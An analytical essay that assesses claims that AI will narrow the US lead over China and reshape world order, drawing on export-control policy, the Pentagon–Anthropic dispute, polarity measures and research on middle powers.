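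The study is good evidence of how governments present their AI policies, but weaker evidence of what their armed forces are doing. One of the papers came from China's education ministry, which was unlikely to discuss targeting. The PLA's requests to suppliers focus much more on military uses. Mixed motives also don't rule out an arms race. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before 1914, and Germany built battleships partly for national prestige, but historians still call their naval buildup an arms race. Whether each side arms in response to the other matters more, and the resemblance between Chinese requests and American programmes suggests that they do to some extent.

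Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, thinks the military danger is real. He argues that American forces depend on very expensive and vulnerable crewed ships, aircraft and tanks, while the United States has fallen far behind China and others in industries such as drones and robots. If he is right, officials have good reason to consider the military implications of Chinese commercial progress. But his argument is largely about commercial industry, so it supports the concern more than the label.

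*The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025) takes a position between the two. It rejects the idea of a single AI arms race and describes how AI intensifies several overlapping competitions in nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare. This seems the most accurate description, and it allows for a dangerous race in one field and ordinary commercial rivalry in another.

Johnson pays little attention to who profits from the language of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies have promoted that language for years. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". The head of an AI company also co-wrote one of the calls to move faster that Johnson quoted in 2022. Some of Washington's alarm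 is therefore a response to American lobbying as well as to Chinese progress.

### Chips

The clearest success for Johnson's prediction came in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, citing their military uses as one reason. It tightened the rules a year later. These controls were much broader than the measures against Huawei because they covered a whole country.

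The October 2022 export controls also went beyond what Johnson expected because no Chinese breakthrough had prompted them. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, points out that they came a month before the release of ChatGPT. A few weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips, with the aim of preventing progress that China had not yet made.

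Policy since 2025 fits Johnson's argument less well. In May of that year the Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to much of the world, two days before it was to take effect. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy. The withdrawal is only weak evidence against Johnson, because the rule mainly concerned countries other than China. In the same month David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, defended chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as necessary "to win the AI race", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Officials can evidently cite the race as a reason to sell chips as well as to withhold them.

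Sales to China itself are harder for Johnson to explain. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling China a weakened chip, the H20. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That is a strategic argument, but an administration that treated any Chinese progress as a security threat would hardly have allowed the sales.

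Many in Congress did not accept it. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* describes a bipartisan bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to adversaries. Johnson writes of "Washington" as though it had one view of China, but his prediction fits these legislators and the officials who wrote the 2022 controls better than the Trump White House.

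### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Current Pentagon policy favours adopting AI quickly, with few conditions from suppliers. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, would not agree. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, Anthropic refused the day before, and on 3 March Hegseth declared its models a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered the models removed within 180 days.

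Hegseth had blacklisted Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic maintains that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to do so.

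Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports Johnson's worry about relations between the Trump administration and Silicon Valley. Google chose to leave Project Maven, but this time the Pentagon removed a company that wanted to continue with two restrictions. The dispute also shows that the caution Johnson hoped would be an American strength is under pressure. Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon feared that one would stop working in battle.

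The Pentagon's exclusion of one of the leading American developers fits badly with the idea that fear of China governs American policy. The surviving designation rests on a law Congress passed in 2018, when its members were worried about foreign suppliers such as Huawei and the Russian firm Kaspersky. Officials may believe that a military competing with China cannot let a supplier set conditions, in which case the rivalry is part of the explanation. But Johnson expected Washington to protect the American lead by building up its own industry and restricting China's, and here it restricted an American company.

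## Would a smaller lead change the world order?

Even if AI narrows the American lead, Johnson's argument also requires that a smaller lead changes the number of leading powers and that the US-led order depends on the American lead. He takes the second claim for granted.

### Two powers now, several later

In his 2022 chapter, Johnson expects two poles in the near term and perhaps several in the longer term. His near-term forecast concerns specialised military research, which smaller states cannot easily copy because of the constraints described earlier. Leadership would therefore be concentrated in the countries with the strongest armed forces, which for Johnson are the United States, China and, to a lesser extent, Russia. His example is supercomputers, where he sees a close contest between the United States, whose machines are more powerful, and China, which has more of them. The example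 is awkward because a Japanese machine, Fugaku, was the world's fastest from June 2020 to May 2022.

Johnson's longer-term forecast is about commercial AI, which smaller states can buy, copy and improve. He expects countries such as South Korea and Singapore to become pioneers in dual-use AI and to influence the standards that govern it. South Korea had already developed the SGR-A1, a semi-autonomous gun for guarding its border with the North, although Johnson thought a lack of investment had left the country behind in AI. Singapore had a national AI programme worth $110 million. According to one of his sources, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* (2018), such countries usually have more capital than labour. This makes technology that replaces labour especially useful to them.

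Johnson writes that China's neighbours will have to pick a side, as in a bipolar world, but also that some of them will become innovators in their own right. These forecasts seem to conflict. The best way to reconcile them is to read them as being about different technologies and different periods. Software for detecting submarines has to be trained on secret sonar recordings, which few navies have, while software for scheduling aircraft repairs can start from what airlines use. The first kind could keep two countries ahead for years while the second slowly strengthens everyone else.

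This makes the forecasts compatible, but it does not explain why one should give way to the other. Commercial AI is already spreading, and open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by a few months, so its effects need not come in a later period. But if the specialised uses decide wars, two powers could stay ahead indefinitely. Johnson needs to explain why the commercial uses will come to matter more, and he does not.

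If AI spreads until every advanced country has much the same technology, the countries with the most factories, energy, money and people will benefit most. This favors China and perhaps India, but Singapore, with about six million people, will not become a pole however good its software is. Johnson's longer-term forecast is more believable as a claim about influence, because a small country can help write AI standards or sell a component that everyone needs without joining the leading powers.

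### Counting the poles

Whether the world is becoming bipolar also depends on what counts as a pole. Brooks and Wohlforth compare several definitions in International Security (Winter 2015/16). For Nuno Monteiro, a great power must be able to fight a sustained campaign alone in at least one region beyond its own. By that definition, the world would stay unipolar even if China's economy were five times as large as America's, provided Beijing did not buy the forces to fight far from home. John Mearsheimer requires only that a great power be able to put up a serious fight against the strongest state, so by his definition the world was already multipolar in 1991.

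Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that polarity is a poor tool for tracking change, because it can only show that nothing has changed or that everything has. They propose a "1+Y+X" scheme instead, in which 1 is the superpower, Y is any state that has risen above the other great powers and might become a superpower, and X is the remaining great powers. They place only China in Y, well ahead of Germany, Japan and Russia but far behind the United States. This scheme fits Johnson's claim about a narrowing gap better than his own vocabulary does, because China can rise a long way within Y before the world has two superpowers.

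They compare military, technological and economic capacity, and some of their figures are as follows.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending, 2014 | $610 billion | $216 billion |
| Share of world GDP, 2014 | 22.5% | 13.4% |
| Research and development spending, 2011 | $429 billion | $208 billion |
| Science and engineering doctorates a year | 32,649 | 31,410 |
| Human capital (the value of people's skills, education and health), 2010 | $99.6 trillion | $13.4 trillion |
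| Royalties and licence fees received | $105 billion | under $1 billion |

China looks strong in what it puts into technology, such as doctorates and research money, but weak in the technology it produces. Royalties are a good measure of that output because foreigners pay them only for technology they want. Brooks and Wohlforth also think GDP makes China look stronger than it is. For example, GDP leaves out the damage from pollution, and foreign-controlled factories make many of China's high-technology exports.

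Their case for a long American lead depends heavily on how hard it is to turn wealth into military power. A government can raise its defence budget in a year, but it needs decades to build up the ships, aircraft and experienced crews of a superpower. AI could shorten that process for software and cheap drones, though hardly for submarines. The technological figures have probably aged worst, because they predate the rise of the Chinese AI developers that now trail the American leaders by months.

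A second measure covers only the ability to operate around the world. In 2003 the political scientist Barry Posen called this "command of the commons", meaning the open sea, space and the air above 15,000 feet. A state has it if it can use those areas more than others can and keep rivals from using them. Posen looked at assets such as aircraft carriers, nuclear attack submarines, satellites, transport aircraft and foreign bases. Brooks and Wohlforth found that the American lead by these criteria in 2013 and 2014 was greater than any in modern history except the United States' own lead between 1991 and the early 2000s.

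China has since improved, but from a low base, and by this measure the world is still unipolar. China's first two carriers, which entered service in 2012 and 2019, launch aircraft from a ramp, which limits the fuel and weapons the aircraft can carry. A third, with catapults, followed in November 2025. The United States has eleven carriers, all nuclear-powered. China's geography is also worse, since it has wary neighbours on most sides, several of which host American forces.

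AI could help China a lot without changing that result. Better software for finding and tracking ships would make the Chinese coast more dangerous for the American navy to approach, but it would not give China a fleet in the Atlantic. The balance of power in east Asia can therefore shift while the global balance stays much the same. Johnson's forecast of bipolarity is much easier to defend for the Indo-Pacific, the subject of his 2022 chapter, than for world politics, which he asked about in 2019.

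Øystein Tunsjø, a Norwegian scholar, objects that nobody applied such a strict test to the Soviet Union. It had no aircraft carriers until the 1970s and was never as strong as the United States. Scholars still called the Cold War bipolar because both countries were far ahead of any third. The United States and China are also far ahead of the rest, so Tunsjø has held since 2018 that the world is bipolar again. His point about consistency is fair. The usual answer is that the Soviet army could threaten western Europe, the Middle East and parts of Asia from its own territory, whereas China dominates no region in that way. But if the gap between second and third place is what matters, China became a pole without catching up with the United States in AI or anything else, and Johnson's mechanism isn't needed to explain the change.

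The third measure is strength in the industries that drive economic growth, on the theory that leading in them can later pay for military power. The result depends on which industries are chosen. A 2021 United Nations list of leading technology suppliers had mostly American companies for AI and big data, while Chinese firms were prominent in 5G equipment, drones and solar panels. By the OECD's count, Chinese researchers published 32,925 papers on AI in 2020 and Americans published 14,944, though American science was cited more. Chinese universities also awarded 49,498 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2019, against 33,759 in the United States. This measure is the most favourable to Johnson, because China is closing in on the United States by it. It is also the furthest removed from military power, since the United States had the world's largest economy for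 decades before it had a comparably powerful army.

### Is AI itself a contest between two countries?

Many people see AI as bipolar, whether or not they see the wider world that way. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. According to Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, the United States and China together have 90 percent of the world's computing power and employ 70 percent of its top machine learning researchers.

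Combined figures like these can make two states look like equals when one holds a very large share. The political scientist William Thompson has suggested calling a system bipolar when two states together hold at least half of the power and each has at least a quarter. Chinese firms control only about 10 percent of AI computing power, according to the Foreign Affairs estimate cited earlier, which is well below the one-quarter threshold. This comparison is only an illustration, because Thompson designed his thresholds for energy use and long-range forces.

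In *Is There an AI Cold War?*, Bryson and Malikova (2021) tested the idea that the United States and China are the two dominant powers in AI. They worried that people were using it to argue against European regulation of technology companies. They had also seen a chart at policy conferences that made China look almost as strong as the United States because somebody had relabelled all the Asian companies on it as Chinese.

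They took every company that had registered at least two patents in 2019 in an international category covering much of AI, and looked up its market value on 10 September 2020. They then totalled the patents and market values for the United States, China, the European Economic Area and the rest of the world. Europe had about as many patents as China. The rest of the world had far more than Europe and China together, in both patents and market value, and the United States had far more than the other three combined.

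Bryson and Malikova acknowledge weaknesses in both measures. Apple, for instance, often prefers secrecy to patents, and a company's market value depends partly on investors' moods and on whether it has sold shares to the public. Huawei has not, so only its patents were counted. Several countries known for their skill in cyber attacks did not appear in the data. The method would also miss much of what has happened since. DeepSeek, for example, is a private company that became important by giving its models away.

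The study is good evidence that AI was not bipolar in 2019 and 2020. But it gives little support to Johnson's multipolar forecast, because the United States was so far ahead of everyone else. It does support his interest in countries other than the United States and China, since their combined strength was greater than China's.

In the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego (2026) makes the fullest recent case that AI could become multipolar, though she accepts that the United States and China still dominate. European Union members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as ten years earlier, and by some estimates venture investment in dual-use AI there grew by around 80 percent in a year. South Korea has drawn its large corporations into arms production and become an important arms exporter. Ukraine tests its drones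 and software in battle, and one ranking puts Israel's AI industry seventh in the world, although its economy is only 29th.

Johnson expects military research to concentrate power and commercial demand to spread it, whereas Bego expects military spending to help smaller countries, much as Cold War contracts helped build Silicon Valley. Her examples suggest that Johnson's distinction between military and commercial technology is the wrong one. A stealth bomber is beyond most countries, but a cheap drone with good targeting software is not, even if it is purely military. However, Bego calls her own projections speculative, and American investment in defence technology is still about three times that of NATO's European members. She is also writing about a market with more competitors, which could exist in a world with one superpower.

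In *The Race Worth Winning*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Leicht and Ball (2026) are less hopeful about middle powers as developers. They define middle powers as countries with capable institutions and industries but no ability to build the most advanced AI. They argue that these countries cannot win the race to build it but could compete and even lead in adapting it to their governments and economies. That would require a lasting guarantee of access to other countries' models. Leicht has also considered a joint effort by middle powers to build their own models, but told Reed (2026) in June that it probably would not happen.

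Johnson's multipolar forecast looks weaker if Leicht and Ball are right. He assumes that commercial technology spreads because firms want to sell it, but a government can stop them, as American chip restrictions have shown. A country that runs its hospitals and army on imported AI may become richer and better defended but less free to defy its supplier. Open-weight models reduce this dependence because nobody can recall a copy, but the best ones come from China, and their developers could stop publishing new ones.

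### What the order rests on

Few people would deny that American military technology helps sustain the Pax Americana, but its contribution is hard to judge because the order has other supports, and one of those could fail first.

Layne (2018), in *The US–Chinese power shift and the end of the Pax Americana*, says the Pax Americana rests on military power, economic power, institutions, and the appeal of American ideas and culture. He draws on hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open international economy needs one dominant state to maintain it. That state buys other countries' goods in a slump, lends when nobody else will, supplies the main reserve currency and protects the sea routes. The United States could do all this after 1945 because it produced half of the world's output. Layne argues that this role becomes harder to sustain as the American share falls.

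A country with the best military AI in the world might still be unable, or unwilling, to absorb its allies' exports. On Layne's account, the order could therefore end even if the United States kept its technological lead. He thinks the decline is well under way, and points out that China overtook the United States as the largest economy in 2014, when adjusted for prices in each country. His timing deserves some caution, because he cited a prediction that China would also take first place at market exchange rates by the early to mid-2020s, and it has not.

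The historian Daniel Sargent, in a 2018 lecture also called *Pax Americana*, defines the order as a hierarchy in which the United States has responsibilities for international order that no other state shares. He adds that it need not cover the whole planet, since during the Cold War it existed alongside a separate Soviet order. This matters for Johnson because, by this definition, a bipolar world would not in itself end the Pax Americana. The order could continue in only the countries that still accept American leadership.

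The order has also survived a serious loss of relative American strength. In 1971 the United States ran its first trade deficit since 1893 and stopped exchanging dollars for gold. Until then it had supported the order by sending money and goods abroad. From the 1980s it instead borrowed foreigners' savings and bought their exports, yet it remained at the centre. If the order could survive that change, it could presumably survive a smaller American lead in AI.

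Sargent nevertheless believed in 2018 that the order was collapsing. Other countries had caught up economically, and Americans had grown tired of the burden. Congress had blocked or refused to join one international agreement after another, and Donald Trump had won an election after asking why the United States should defend rich allies. Brooks and Wohlforth thought it very unlikely that Washington would choose to give up a superpower's forces, and so far it has not. But it can keep those forces and still stop promising to defend other countries, and no advantage in AI would prevent that.

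Johnson's reply that the hierarchy depends on protection is a good one. Sargent himself counts military security among the main sources of American authority. Japan and South Korea accept American leadership partly because they expect the United States to defend them, and that expectation depends on how much the United States would lose in a war. If Chinese drones and missiles could sink a large part of an American fleet, an ally might doubt that a president would send one, even if every American ship were better than its Chinese counterpart. China has to create this doubt only in its own region, while the United States also has commitments in Europe and the Middle East. Layne cites a RAND study which found that China had narrowed the military gap in east Asia surprisingly fast but had not closed it.

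This reply supports a more modest version of Johnson's premise, that the lead matters because allies' confidence depends on it. Even so, a smaller lead need not weaken the alliances immediately. States that fear a strong neighbour often move closer to a distant protector, as Australia, India and Japan have done with the United States while China has armed. A growing Chinese threat can therefore strengthen the American order in Asia as long as the allies trust American protection, but it can quickly weaken that order once they lose that trust.
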